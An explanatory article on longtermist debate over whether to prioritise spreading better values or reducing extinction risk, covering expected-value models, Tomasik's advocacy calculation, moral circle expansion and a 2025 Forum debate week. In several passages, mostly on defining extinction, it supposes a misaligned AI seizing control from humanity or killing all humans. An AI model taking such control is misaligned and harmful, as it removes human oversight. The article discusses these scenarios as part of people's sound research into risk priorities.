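# Value Spreading versus Extinction Risk Reduction as Longtermist Priorities

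## The choice between survival and better values

Value spreading and extinction risk reduction are two strategies for improving the very long-run future. The first means trying to change what people or AI systems care about, and the second means trying to prevent events that would leave no future to improve. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, have argued since about 2013 over which strategy should get additional donations and researchers.

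The argument takes place within longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily, or most, in deciding what to do now. The future could last for millions or billions of years and hold far more lives than the past. Those lives matter no less because they come later, and what people do now may affect how they go or whether they happen at all. Sittler (2018) modelled this reasoning mathematically and listed priorities that different writers had already drawn from it, including shaping how civilisation develops, preventing extinction and reducing the risk of severe suffering.

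The longtermist case for preventing extinction usually needs the premise that adding good lives to the future is itself good. Without it, extinction is still terrible for the billions of people who die, but the absence of all later generations is no additional loss. Many philosophers reject the premise, including some who hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody who exists or will exist anyway. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that people who agree that extinction would be a catastrophe agree much less about why. The premise is weaker than total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total wellbeing. Someone can accept the premise and still think that each extra happy life adds a little less value than the one before.

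Rejecting the premise weakens the case for work on survival more than the case for work on values. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, explained why in Toby Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), where users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the two strategies. He sees no value in ensuring that future beings exist for their own sake. But if humanity survives, the welfare of an astronomical number of beings could be at stake, and he gives them priority because there would be so many.

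### What each strategy involves

Pandemic defence is the clearest example of work on survival. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, bunkers, and far-UVC lighting for physical sterilisation. A foundation or a single country can pay for these without first persuading others. AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, is usually also counted as work on survival, because a very capable system with other goals might take control from humanity.

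Work on spreading better values includes advocacy for animals and for digital minds, meaning computer systems that might have experiences. Much of this advocacy aims at moral circle expansion, which means getting people and societies to take the interests of all sentient beings into account. A campaign against battery cages helps hens today, but its longtermist defenders also hope that concern for hens will last and extend to minds nobody has built yet. They worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. One example would be a civilisation that ran huge numbers of digital minds and treated them as farms now treat livestock.

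Values change, so a campaign that succeeds this century may have no effect a thousand years from now. Whether its effects last depends largely on lock-in, an event after which values or institutions become very hard to change for an extremely long time. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists several candidates: a handover of control from humanity to AI, a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. The paper also describes ways to improve how these events turn out that involve little or no value spreading, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space or treaty clauses that force governments to reauthorise major agreements. Value spreading is therefore only one way to improve the future if humanity survives, though it is the one effective altruists have debated longest.

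### The two-factor model

Both sides can state their disagreement with one formula:

*expected value of the future = probability of survival × value given survival*

Expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The model sets the value of futures in which survival fails at zero, so they add nothing to the average. MacAskill and Trammell write the result as S × F, where S stands for surviving up to 2100 and F for flourishing. They assume that nobody can now affect the chance of surviving the centuries after that, so this chance multiplies the value of every option equally and does not change how the options compare.

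Suppose the probability of survival is 0.9 and a surviving future is worth 50, on a scale where 100 is the best future within reach. The product is 45. Raising the probability of survival to 0.95 would increase the product to 47.5, while raising the value to 53 would increase it to 47.7. The gains are similar because the first project raises the probability by 5.6 percent and the second raises the value by 6 percent.

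A 1 percent improvement in survival and a 1 percent improvement in value each raise the product by 1 percent, whatever the size of the factors. The formula alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either strategy, and the dispute is over which factor a given effort would increase by a larger percentage. "Percent" here means a share of the factor's present size, not a percentage point. Survival at 0.9 can improve by at most 11 percent, because it cannot exceed 1, while a value of 50 could double. MacAskill and Trammell base their case for flourishing on this kind of gap, but a factor with more room to improve is not necessarily easier to improve.

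Many real projects move both factors. *Beyond Existential Risk* handles them by splitting the change in expected value into two parts:

*(new survival probability − old survival probability) × old value + new survival probability × (new value − old value)*

The first product is the action's "existential impact", and the second is its "trajectory impact". A project that achieved both improvements in the example above would have an existential impact of 2.5 (0.05 × 50) and a trajectory impact of 2.85 (0.95 × 3).

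An action can also improve one part while worsening the other. In the paper's example, new bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at every later time. If the surviving future would otherwise be worth 100, the government would add 1 through survival and subtract 5 through trajectory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Anyone who followed it here would choose the government, for a net loss of 4.

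All this arithmetic assumes that the value of the future, given survival, is positive. If that value is zero, a higher chance of survival adds nothing, and a percentage gain in value has no meaning. If it is negative, work on survival does harm. With a 0.9 chance of survival and a value of −50, the product is −45, and raising the chance to 0.95 lowers the product to −47.5. Work on values still helps, since moving the value from −50 to −47 raises the product from −45 to −42.3. The case for work on survival, unlike the case for work on values, therefore depends on whether the future will be good on balance.

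MacAskill and Trammell explicitly assume that the future's value is positive, but others dispute this. John Salter, commenting in the 2025 thread, thought that the far future looks negative on average on its current course, and that reducing extinction risk therefore multiplies the harm. Asked why he did not then favour extinction, he said it would be hard to pursue without breaking good rules such as those against lying and killing. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* defends the claim in its title, but concedes that extrapolating only from the present welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals leaves the matter unclear. Rozendal (2019) argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that the answer depends largely on how much one believes totalism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, rather than asymmetric views, which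 give suffering more weight.

### Four meanings of "extinction"

The formula also needs a line between surviving and not surviving, and writers in this debate have drawn it in at least four places.

MacAskill distinguishes human extinction from total extinction. Human extinction is the end of *Homo sapiens* and its descendants, among whom he includes people whose minds run on computers. Total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI. Human extinction could happen without total extinction. An AI that killed every human could go on to build a civilisation, and so could another species, since the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

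In *On values spreading*, Dickens (2015) uses "extinction risk" more broadly, to cover any event that collapses civilisation so far that highly good outcomes are out of reach. This includes a permanent collapse that people survive.

MacAskill and Trammell's model defines survival by the value of the future rather than by who is alive. They set the value of a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of the futures a person thinks possible, at 100 percent. Survival fails if an event all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They intend this as a precise version of existential catastrophe, an event that permanently removes nearly all the value the future could have had. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, in *Existential Risk*, likewise covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of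 a misaligned superintelligence that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves humans, much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

| Event | Human extinction | Total extinction | Dickens's usage | Near-zero value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills all humans and no other intelligence follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses for good, with some human survivors | No | No | Yes | Yes, if almost no value remains |
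| AI kills all humans and pursues worthless goals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes control, pursues worthless goals and keeps some humans alive | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| AI replaces humans, and conscious AI systems live good lives | Yes | No | Unclear | No |

Whether AI alignment counts as work on survival or on the value of the future depends on what "survival" means. If it means avoiding a future of near-zero value, alignment is work on survival. If it means avoiding total extinction, alignment is almost entirely work on the value of the future, because an AI that takes over would itself survive. If it means human survival, alignment is some of both, and the split depends on how likely a takeover is to kill everyone.

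Whether an intervention improves survival or the value of the future can depend on how survival is defined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance of total extinction, a 9 percent chance of takeover by an AI with worthless goals, and a 90 percent chance of a human-led future worth 50. If the first two outcomes are worth nothing, the expected value is 45. If takeover counts as a failure to survive, the probability of survival is 0.9 and the average value given survival is 50. If only total extinction counts, the probability of survival is 0.99 and the average value falls to about 45.5, because it includes the worthless AI futures. If alignment research turned every takeover into a human-led future, the expected value would rise to 49.5 under either definition, but the whole gain would come from survival under the first and from value under the second.

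MacAskill and Trammell define survival as avoiding a future of near-zero value. If it meant avoiding only a future of exactly zero value, they point out, almost all current longtermist work, including the prevention of AI takeover, would arguably count as work on flourishing. They chose the near-zero line because they do not want to win the argument by reclassifying that work.

### The debate week of March 2025

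The ambiguity became apparent when the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, held a debate week on the question from 17 to 23 March 2025. Longtermists' attention had already been shifting. According to *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, people who a decade earlier focused on events that would kill everyone now more often work on dangers such as extreme concentration of power. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, worried that a movement that discussed only extinction would never examine projects to improve the future in other ways.

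Users marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the statement: "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...". According to the footnotes, "on the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no prior preference, and "our" referred to Earth-originating intelligent life, so the vote was about total extinction. Increases in value counted only if they came by means other than reducing extinction risk. Tremlett added that it would not count as extinction if AI systems had killed all humans but were conscious and living good lives.

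Voters interpreted the statement differently. William Kiely ignored the definition of "our" because he thought it completely changed the statement's meaning, and he voted "fairly strongly agree". Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the definition and voted the other way because he thought almost all work on AI risk was about improving futures in which Earth-originating intelligence survives, even if every human dies. Ryan Greenblatt favoured work against AI takeover and said his answer depended on whether a takeover that left humans alive counted as extinction.

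The estimates diverged just as widely in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held on the first day. The researcher Fin Moorhouse put the risk of extinction in the defined sense at much less than 1 percent this century, because he could hardly think of an AI catastrophe that even AIs would not survive. MacAskill preferred to estimate the risk of reaching a point of no return, which he put at 1 to 5 percent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk at about 90 percent without a global moratorium on superintelligence. Colbourn is far more pessimistic about AI, but he also doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, so he regarded as extinction a takeover that Moorhouse would count as survival.

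During the week, Tremlett suggested changing the definition so that a world containing only AI without consciousness or moral worth would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagree about what has moral value would then disagree about what extinction is, and he asked how to treat an AI system with a little moral value in one component. He proposed a different vote, with one side for securing any future at all or making human control more likely, and the other for improving the futures that humans or AI systems end up controlling. That would put preventing AI takeover back on the first side, where most people expect it, without requiring anyone to decide which minds matter.

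Dan Keys raised the difficulty that the same work may be best both for ensuring survival and for improving the future if we survive, however the two goals are defined. Avoiding a serious car crash is very valuable both because the crash might kill you and because you might survive it much worse off. Preventing an AI takeover could be valuable for the same two reasons. Tremlett answered that people should vote according to where they thought most of the benefit lay.

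The closing post, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as an image, without a count. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because people read the statement so differently. The comments are more informative. Many who agreed said they doubted anyone could improve the far future on purpose, while those who disagreed often argued that few people were trying, or that survival without better values might not be worth much. For its debate week in March 2026, the Forum took up a narrower question, which Tremlett (2026) announced in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*: whether a world where AI goes well for humans will by default go well for other sentient beings too.

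## The case for spreading values

Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so governments will probably spend heavily on preventing it whatever a few altruists do. Far fewer people share those altruists' more unusual values. On these grounds, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in 2013 that people with rare values can do more good by spreading them than by working to prevent extinction. His essay on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, includes a short calculation that writers on both sides have since used.

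### Tomasik's calculation

Tomasik's main example is utilitronium, a hypothetical form of matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Some utilitarians would like to fill the universe with it, while most other people find the idea boring or pointless. Tomasik was not recommending it himself. He cares more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, and he worries that space colonisation would create a great deal of suffering. He was working out what utilitarians who do want utilitronium should do, and his calculation uses five quantities:

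- *N* is the number of people competing to decide what the future looks like.
- *U* is the number of them who support utilitronium.
- *P* is the probability that humans survive and colonise space.
- *X* is the percentage by which some amount of work on survival raises *P*.
- *Y* is the percentage by which the same amount of advocacy raises *U*.

He gives a universe full of utilitronium a value of 1 and an empty universe a value of 0. Any other future is worth so little by comparison that he first treats it as 0 too. He also assumes that everyone competing has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, or else that they divide the universe's resources equally. Either way, the expected value of the future is P × U/N, and the two kinds of work add:

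*gain from survival work = X% × P × U/N*

*gain from advocacy = Y% × P × U/N*

Everything cancels except X and Y. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1, whereas a similar organisation promoting utilitronium might achieve a Y of 1, 5 or 10.

Y can be large because U is small. If 50 million people out of 500 million already supported utilitronium, winning 50,000 more would raise U by only 0.1 percent. If there were 5,000 supporters, 50 more would raise it by 1 percent. Each convert adds the same expected value, P/N, whatever the movement's size, but survival is worth less to a supporter when U is small, because humanity will almost certainly use the future for something else. Converts may also be easier to find while few people have heard the idea.

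Tomasik then dropped the assumption that other futures are worthless. If each is worth E, survival work also protects that value, and its gain becomes roughly X% × P × (U/N + E). Dividing this by the gain from advocacy gives:

*survival work ÷ advocacy = (X/Y) × [1 + E/(U/N)]*

In his example, one person in 100,000 supports utilitronium (U/N = 10⁻⁵) and an ordinary future is worth a ten-thousandth of the best one (E = 10⁻⁴). The term in brackets is 1 + 10, so the ratio is 11X/Y, and survival work is better only if X is more than an eleventh of Y. If 500 million people were competing, 5,000 of them would be supporters. Tomasik thought X might then be a thousandth of Y or less, which would make advocacy at least 90 times as valuable as survival work.

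If X is 0.1, advocacy breaks even at a Y of 1.1, or 55 converts, which seems easy for an organisation with millions of dollars. The number of converts needed depends on E, however. Someone who thinks an ordinary future is worth a hundredth of the best one, rather than a ten-thousandth, would need about 5,000 converts to break even, which would double the movement. The argument is therefore strongest for people who see almost no value in the futures most others want.

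The numbers for X and Y are guesses, and Dickens objected that such inputs come from intuition rather than from evidence about how easily values change. Y is even harder to estimate because, as Tomasik explains in a footnote, U/N is meant to be the share of supporters in the far future, so a convert today counts only to the extent that they raise that later share. If nine-tenths of the effect fades, a Y of 1 becomes 0.1, the same as Tomasik's figure for X.

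Tomasik also mistakenly describes X as a reduction in extinction risk. His formula, X% × P, gives the gain from raising the chance of survival, P, by X percent. Cutting the extinction risk, 1 − P, by X percent would instead add X% × (1 − P) to the chance of survival. When P is 0.9, this gain is a ninth of what his formula gives, which makes reducing extinction risk look less valuable. When P is 0.1, it is nine times as much. Tomasik guessed only that P was above 10 percent and perhaps above 40 percent, so the correction could favour either side.

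Tomasik's case also depends on the claim that good values would not win without help. Organisms that misunderstand the physical world tend to die out, which favours intelligence, but he saw no similar pressure towards the things he cares about. The same reasoning applies to anyone with a rare goal, and he mentions people who want to maximise proofs in number theory or converts to Christianity. If they all followed his advice, they would spend their effort competing with one another, and he later disowned the essay to the extent that it encourages this.

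The calculation gives less support to animal advocacy, which is most of the value spreading that effective altruists do, so animal advocacy needs a different argument. Many people already have some concern for animals, and as Dickens pointed out, this makes raising their number by 1 percent much harder than raising the number of utilitronium supporters by 1 percent.

### Moral circle expansion

Jacy Reese Anthis co-founded Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how societies come to care about more kinds of beings. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), he tentatively favoured moral circle expansion over AI alignment. He chose AI alignment for the comparison because it was probably effective altruists' favourite way to reduce extinction risk.

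Anthis thinks the expected value of the far future is close to zero, in which case survival adds little. He thinks this partly because he sees a significant chance, "somewhere around 5-30%", that the moral circle will never reach all sentient beings. He calls this a very intuitive estimate and says he is not prepared to justify it. He is most worried about small or strange artificial minds, such as a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and has no facial expressions to show that it suffers.

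A failure rate of 5 to 30 percent does not by itself bring the average value of the future down to zero. If every failure produces a bad future and every success a good one, the bad futures would have to be about 2.3 times as bad as the good ones are good at a 30 percent failure rate, and 19 times as bad at 5 percent. Anthis guesses that a given amount of energy could do far more harm if used to produce suffering than it could do good if used to produce happiness. A reader who doubts this can accept his failure rate and still expect a good future.

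Anthis also describes why powerful beings might create minds that suffer. They might want a labour force, subjects for experiments, or participants in war games and safaris. They might threaten to torture beings that a rival cares about. Suffering could be useful to them, since punishment may motivate workers better than reward, and a nostalgic simulation of good defeating evil needs victims. Anthis does not expect factory farms to last into the far future, because animals are an inefficient way to make food. But he doubts that efficiency will remove every such use of sentient beings, partly because people seem to enjoy power over them more than power over barren landscapes.

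Anthis argues that moral circle expansion is more neglected than AI alignment. He knew of only one organisation in effective altruism, his own, that worked explicitly on moral circle expansion for the sake of the far future, while several worked on alignment. The gap disappears if farmed-animal charities are counted. Those ranked highest by Animal Charity Evaluators had combined budgets of about $7.5 million in 2016, against an estimated $6.6 million for all alignment work. Anthis puts more weight on the argument that people have selfish reasons to want AI that follows its designers' intentions, but few to care about minds outside the moral circle. He therefore expects alignment to keep attracting more support.

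He conceded that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and called this the strongest argument for alignment. Alignment researchers also had a better record of published results, though they had received more money. Setting neglectedness aside, he judged alignment "a little more tractable".

Gregory Lewis, who had given Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis publish the post, objected that few of the ways AI could go badly depend on how widely its designers' concern extends. Designers who ignore animals might still build a system that learns better values than theirs, while those who care about every sentient being might be selfish or mistaken about something else, or might fail because of an arms race or a technical error. Another commenter added that advocacy matters only if AI's creators are open to persuasion, would not reach the same view on their own,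 and do not build a system that would reflect on the question for them. Anthis answered that such reflection might depend heavily on the values it starts from. If he is right, advocacy before AI takes over important decisions could matter even if its designers plan to let it reconsider their values.

Lewis also doubted that animal charities were targeting the right people. He suggested that a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind would make more sense than a campaign to abolish factory farming if the aim is to influence the people who build AI. Anthis expected such direct approaches to provoke a backlash, and thought it would be hard to move AI researchers' views far from those of their society. He preferred farmed-animal advocacy because farms resemble the futures he fears, in which most people ignore vast numbers of sentient beings.

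That preference assumes that concern for one group leads to concern for others. Anthis and Paez (2021) gathered evidence for this assumption in *Moral circle expansion*. Their definition doesn't require an expansion to be good, so people can agree that one has happened and still think it was a mistake.

Proponents of value spreading cite historical campaigners such as William Wilberforce, who fought the slave trade and helped found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. They also cite psychological studies in which people who are prejudiced against other species tend to be prejudiced against other human groups. This evidence makes a link between concern for animals and concern for other groups plausible, but it does not show that persuading someone to care about hens will make them care about a digital mind. A general disposition to accept hierarchy could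 explain both prejudices.

Some of Anthis and Paez's own evidence suggests that changing attitudes may achieve little. In one poll, 87 percent of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet the share who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 to 6 percent since 1999. Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle people report from the one their choices reveal, and they think the second has clearly narrowed if one counts the more than 100 billion animals on factory farms. They do not expect women or ethnic minorities to lose the consideration they have gained. They think the circle is more likely to keep expanding but stop before it includes all sentient beings, especially artificial ones.

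The moral circle could also expand too far, giving resources to beings with no moral claim to them and leaving less for everyone else. Anthis and Paez reply that societies have wrongly excluded groups far more often than they have wrongly included them. They also argue that people unsure which moral theory is right should weigh each option by how plausible they find the theories that recommend it. They think this favours including all sentient beings, since most plausible theories give such beings some weight.

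### The room left for improvement

One reader on Felicifia told Tomasik that "values spreading" was too narrow, and that people should compare survival work with anything that makes life better if humans survive, including a helpful habit that spreads from person to person. Tomasik could think of no indirect approach that would be more effective per dollar than advocating for utilitronium. MacAskill and Trammell take the broader view, and their idea of work on flourishing includes preventing military coups carried out with AI, choosing the goals of AI systems, and setting rules for asteroid mining that could become precedents for the rest of space.

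Some of this work is nearly the opposite of promoting a particular ideal. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people should act as though they had almost no idea what the best future looks like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather society reach a state in which it can work out the answer and act on it, so someone could accept his whole case for flourishing and still oppose a campaign for utilitronium.

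His illustrative numbers are a survival probability S of 0.8 and a value given survival F of 0.1, where 1 is the best feasible future. The expected value, S × F, is 0.08. How much better it is to improve F depends on what counts as an equal amount of progress on each factor:

| Improvement to each factor | Gain through S | Gain through F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of its present size | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1 |
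| 1 percentage point | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 1 percent of its distance from the maximum | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |

The ratio of 8 is S divided by F, because a percentage point added to either factor is multiplied by the other. The ratio of 36 also reflects F's larger gap, since F is 0.9 short of its maximum and S is only 0.2 short. Closing the gap in F would add 0.72 to the expected value. Closing the gap in S, by removing every risk to survival, would add 0.02, the same as raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent.

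MacAskill and Trammell prefer the measure that gives a ratio of 36. With other values of S and F that they find reasonable, the ratio ranges from 1.9 to 9,801, and their own estimate is about 100. The ratio is very sensitive to F. With S at 0.8, raising F from 1 to 10 percent lowers the ratio from 396 to 36. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill once thought F was below 1 percent but has since revised his view.

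The 90 percent loss implied by the low figure for F needs a defence. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a future in which everybody is happy and free could lose most of its possible value through a single mistake. They imagine a hundred billion people at any one time, no war and very little animal suffering. This civilisation might be tiny compared with what the resources of space allow, or its people might own digital minds as property. They might also misunderstand what makes a life go well, and fill the world with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge matter too, or pursue friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as a product of many such factors. If five factors each reached 60 percent of their maximum, the product would be only about 8 percent.

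Their conclusion depends on a demanding scale. If a wonderful but flawed future is worth less than half as much as the best one, then a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than having the flawed future for certain. Many people would refuse that bet. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious when put this way, but they find it hard to construct a plausible moral theory on which most pleasant futures come close to the best. Someone who holds such a theory should put F much higher and see less to gain from improving it.

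In the Forethought supplement, MacAskill and Trammell also argue that survival work is worth less than it first seems, because a world in need of rescue is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. On average, F is 10 percent and the risk is 20 percent. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that they saved the badly run world, because it accounts for 19 of the 20 points of average risk. The expected value of F is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19, or 1.9 percent, so survival work is worth about a fifth of what the 10 percent average suggested.

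The size of this effect depends on the invented gap between the two worlds. If F were 12 percent in the well-run world and 8 percent in the other, with the same risks, F would fall only from 10 to 8.2 percent. The correlation could also be reversed. If computers can do far more with the same hardware than we thought, AI takeover becomes more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also achieve more. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is stronger, though they call this debatable.

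MacAskill and Trammell also extend the argument from neglectedness. The US government assumes that Americans would pay about $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, the country should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills every American. They do not expect it to spend that much, but they think clearer signs of danger would prompt some of this spending, and they note that AI safety and biosecurity have already gained much more attention. They see no comparable demand for putting distant galaxies to their best use. They guess that flourishing is roughly 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival.

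The lack of demand also makes the work harder, because advocates must persuade people to care about something new instead of showing them a threat to what they already value. Some people will have reasons to resist. Owners of AI systems, for example, might oppose giving those systems rights. Many reforms also need national or international regulation, and new fields take years to grow. Advanced AI may already have settled the important questions by then. MacAskill and Trammell write that "if the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails here". Their main reason for hope is that preventing AI takeover once looked just as intractable, even to them, until researchers and new organisations found useful things to do.

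They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness. Taken literally, their estimates would still put flourishing ahead by a factor of 100 because of its greater scale, yet they conclude only that the two causes are at least "in the same ballpark". This caution is sensible, because improving flourishing may be expensive. At S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, a percentage point of flourishing is worth eight percentage points of survival. Survival work would still be the better choice if the same money bought ten times as many points of survival, and nobody has yet measured how many points of either a dollar buys.

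## The case for reducing extinction risk first

In 2014 Michael Dickens gave his entire donations budget to The Humane League, an animal charity, and in 2015 he gave it to Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. At the time he thought spreading good values was the most important way to affect the far future. In *On values spreading* he favored reducing extinction risk instead, though without much confidence, since he had held the opposite view about a month before he began writing.

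Dickens doubted the evidence for advocacy. Researchers struggle to find out whether animal charities get people to eat less meat, let alone whether they change people's fundamental views about animals. Someone who gives up eggs may care more about hens and pass that concern on, but Dickens found little evidence that this happens. He concluded that claims about the long-run effects of advocacy had no better support than claims about preventing extinction.

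He also doubted that he had the right values to spread. He thought he had reflected on his values more carefully than perhaps 99.9 percent of people, but that left about 7 million who had reflected as carefully, and many of them disagreed with him. He was confident that many animals matter, but not that people should fill the universe with tiny happy beings. This is a problem for Tomasik's calculation, which favours advocacy most strongly for rare values, because advocates have more reason to question a value that few careful people share.

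Dickens thought values were improving anyway, and cited the psychologist Steven Pinker on the decline of violence and the philosopher Peter Singer on the widening of compassion. He thought advocacy might speed this up but wasn't very urgent, whereas civilisation had perhaps a 20 percent chance of collapsing within a hundred years. Preventing collapse would also be a hedge, because people with very different values can agree on it, and survival gives them time to work out which values are right.

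Tomasik had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same agreement, arguing that if almost everyone wants to survive, other people will pay to reduce extinction risk. In the version of his essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he answers the complaint that governments spend little on this by counting biosecurity and nuclear non-proliferation. He also thinks that more than 99 percent of catastrophic risks fall short of extinction, so early disasters will prompt governments to spend more. That is plausible for dangers that give a warning, but governments would have no chance to respond if the first disaster killed everyone.

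Dickens allowed for one case in which values would be urgent: if a superintelligent AI took control and kept its values permanently, people would have to get those values right beforehand. He judged extinction considerably more likely than a lock-in of bad values that left humans alive. Tomasik replied in the comments that if the chance of extinction was 20 percent and human-level AI arrived this century, the other 80 percent would consist mostly of futures in which AI favoured particular values or gave most of the power to particular groups. Such futures would then have a probability above 40 percent, so if even half of them were bad, the bad ones would be at least as likely as extinction. Dickens admitted that he had spent many hours thinking about the subject without considering this a likely possibility, and he took this as a reason to distrust his own reasoning about the far future.

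### Competing with other people's values

In *Against moral advocacy*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) raised a different objection to attempts to make future people care more about animals, God or their ancestors. He thought success far-fetched, but mainly argued that even success would not be particularly desirable. In a passage quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie*, he also says he is glad to work on a cause that most people believe to be good, because altruists depend heavily on the rest of the world's support.

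Value spreading can waste effort, even on Tomasik's own numbers. Suppose ten groups of equal size want different things from the future, and each can either raise the chance of survival by 0.1 percent or raise its own membership by 5 percent. Advocacy looks 50 times better to each group. But if all ten choose it and recruit from one another, each still has a tenth of the population. If all ten had worked on survival instead, the chance of survival would have risen by about 1 percent, which every group would have welcomed.

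Tomasik considered this problem in the original essay but set it aside. He argued that one person's choice has little influence on people with other values, and that even if nine friends followed his example, the lost survival work would be only ten times his own, while advocacy might be 10 or 100 times as effective. Christiano's post later partly changed his mind. The retraction note at the top of the essay on Reducing Suffering describes such competition as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by competing but all do worse when everyone competes. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), first written six weeks after Christiano's post, recommends that groups with different values bargain instead of fighting for everything. It suggests promoting moral tolerance, democracy and global governance to make such bargains easier.

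The note exempts one kind of value spreading, which is helping people discover what they really care about through arguments and thought experiments. This does not set people against each other, and Tomasik thinks they should welcome it. Dickens agreed that good arguments usually help even when their author is wrong, provided the audience can judge them. But a commenter on his essay pointed out that this kind of persuasion can wait, because a future civilisation that is safe and free of economic pressure to abandon its values will have plenty of time for rational discussion. If advocates rely on other methods, it is unclear why anybody should think their values are correct.

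Anthis replies that moral circle expansion takes little from anyone. When he brings it up, he never hears people say they like keeping their moral circle small. He thinks most people hold a small circle casually and are willing, even happy, to change it, unlike their religion or their devotion to their family. He adds that AI alignment has opponents too, so rejecting every cause that somebody dislikes would rule it out as well. Dickens made the related point that chickens have an interest in not being tortured but cannot campaign for it, so speaking for them may itself be a form of cooperation.

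Anthis's reply describes what people say when agreeing requires no sacrifice. Few people defend cruelty to hens, but many buy cheap eggs, and the owners of profitable digital workers might likewise oppose widening the moral circle. At the symposium that Tremlett organised in March 2025, the philanthropic adviser Tyler John said that attempts to change the long-run future are long-term power grabs by people with particular values, a view he described as cynical and oversimplified. He inferred that the most neglected projects are those that shift no power until the distant future, because people who want power today have no reason to fight over them.

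Bargaining could also reduce the number of people advocates need to convert. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can use it either to simulate copies of themselves or to create something that everybody values. Suppose, for illustration, that each person values a galaxy of copies of herself at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at 0.001. Anyone who switches to the shared good alone gives up 1 and gets back 0.001, but if all million switch together, each gives up 1 and gets 1,000. A weak concern that nearly everyone shares could therefore decide how people use most of the universe, provided they can make binding agreements. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* likewise suggests that fairly little concern for suffering might have a large effect.

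### Whether changes in values last

Dickens quotes Christiano's estimate that persuading another 10 percent of the world to share Christiano's values would raise the value of the future by less than 1 percent through its effect on later values. Even after a tenfold discount of this kind, Tomasik's highest guess for advocacy would be ten times his guess for survival work.

One reason to discount value spreading is that later generations might arrive at the right values anyway, in which case converts today add little. Dickens thought that most disagreement with his own utilitarianism came from well-known biases, and that people would change their minds if technology let them feel what it is like to be a chicken. Tomasik replied that one could equally modify people to recognise how amazing paperclips are. Dickens saw a difference between changing people's preferences directly and giving them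 a new experience, after which they form their own preferences. Tomasik also noted that most members of LessWrong, a forum whose users think a lot about bias, are not utilitarians of Dickens's kind.

The disagreement is partly about what values are. Tomasik observed that people who want whatever a wise and well-informed group would want have much less reason to spread their present views than people committed to the values they happen to hold. Forethought, in *Convergence and Compromise*, expects only limited convergence. People of almost every outlook now value health, wealth and autonomy, but all three are useful for nearly any goal, so this agreement is poor evidence that people will agree about what to do once they have plenty of them.

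If values do not converge, they may drift, and then winning converts today matters little because their influence will not last. Michelle Hutchinson argues in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that the effects of most actions fade within years, and almost always within centuries. Because the effects of extinction do not fade, she sees preventing it as the clearest way to make a difference trillions of years from now.

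Even when a campaign wins a permanent change, the change might have happened later without it. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Vasco Grilo supposed that the European Union's ban on battery cages would last forever. He still thought that hens would eventually have left their cages without the campaign, and that the ban brought this forward by perhaps 3 to 10 years. An advance of ten years would change the distant future only if something during those years permanently settled how people treat animals.

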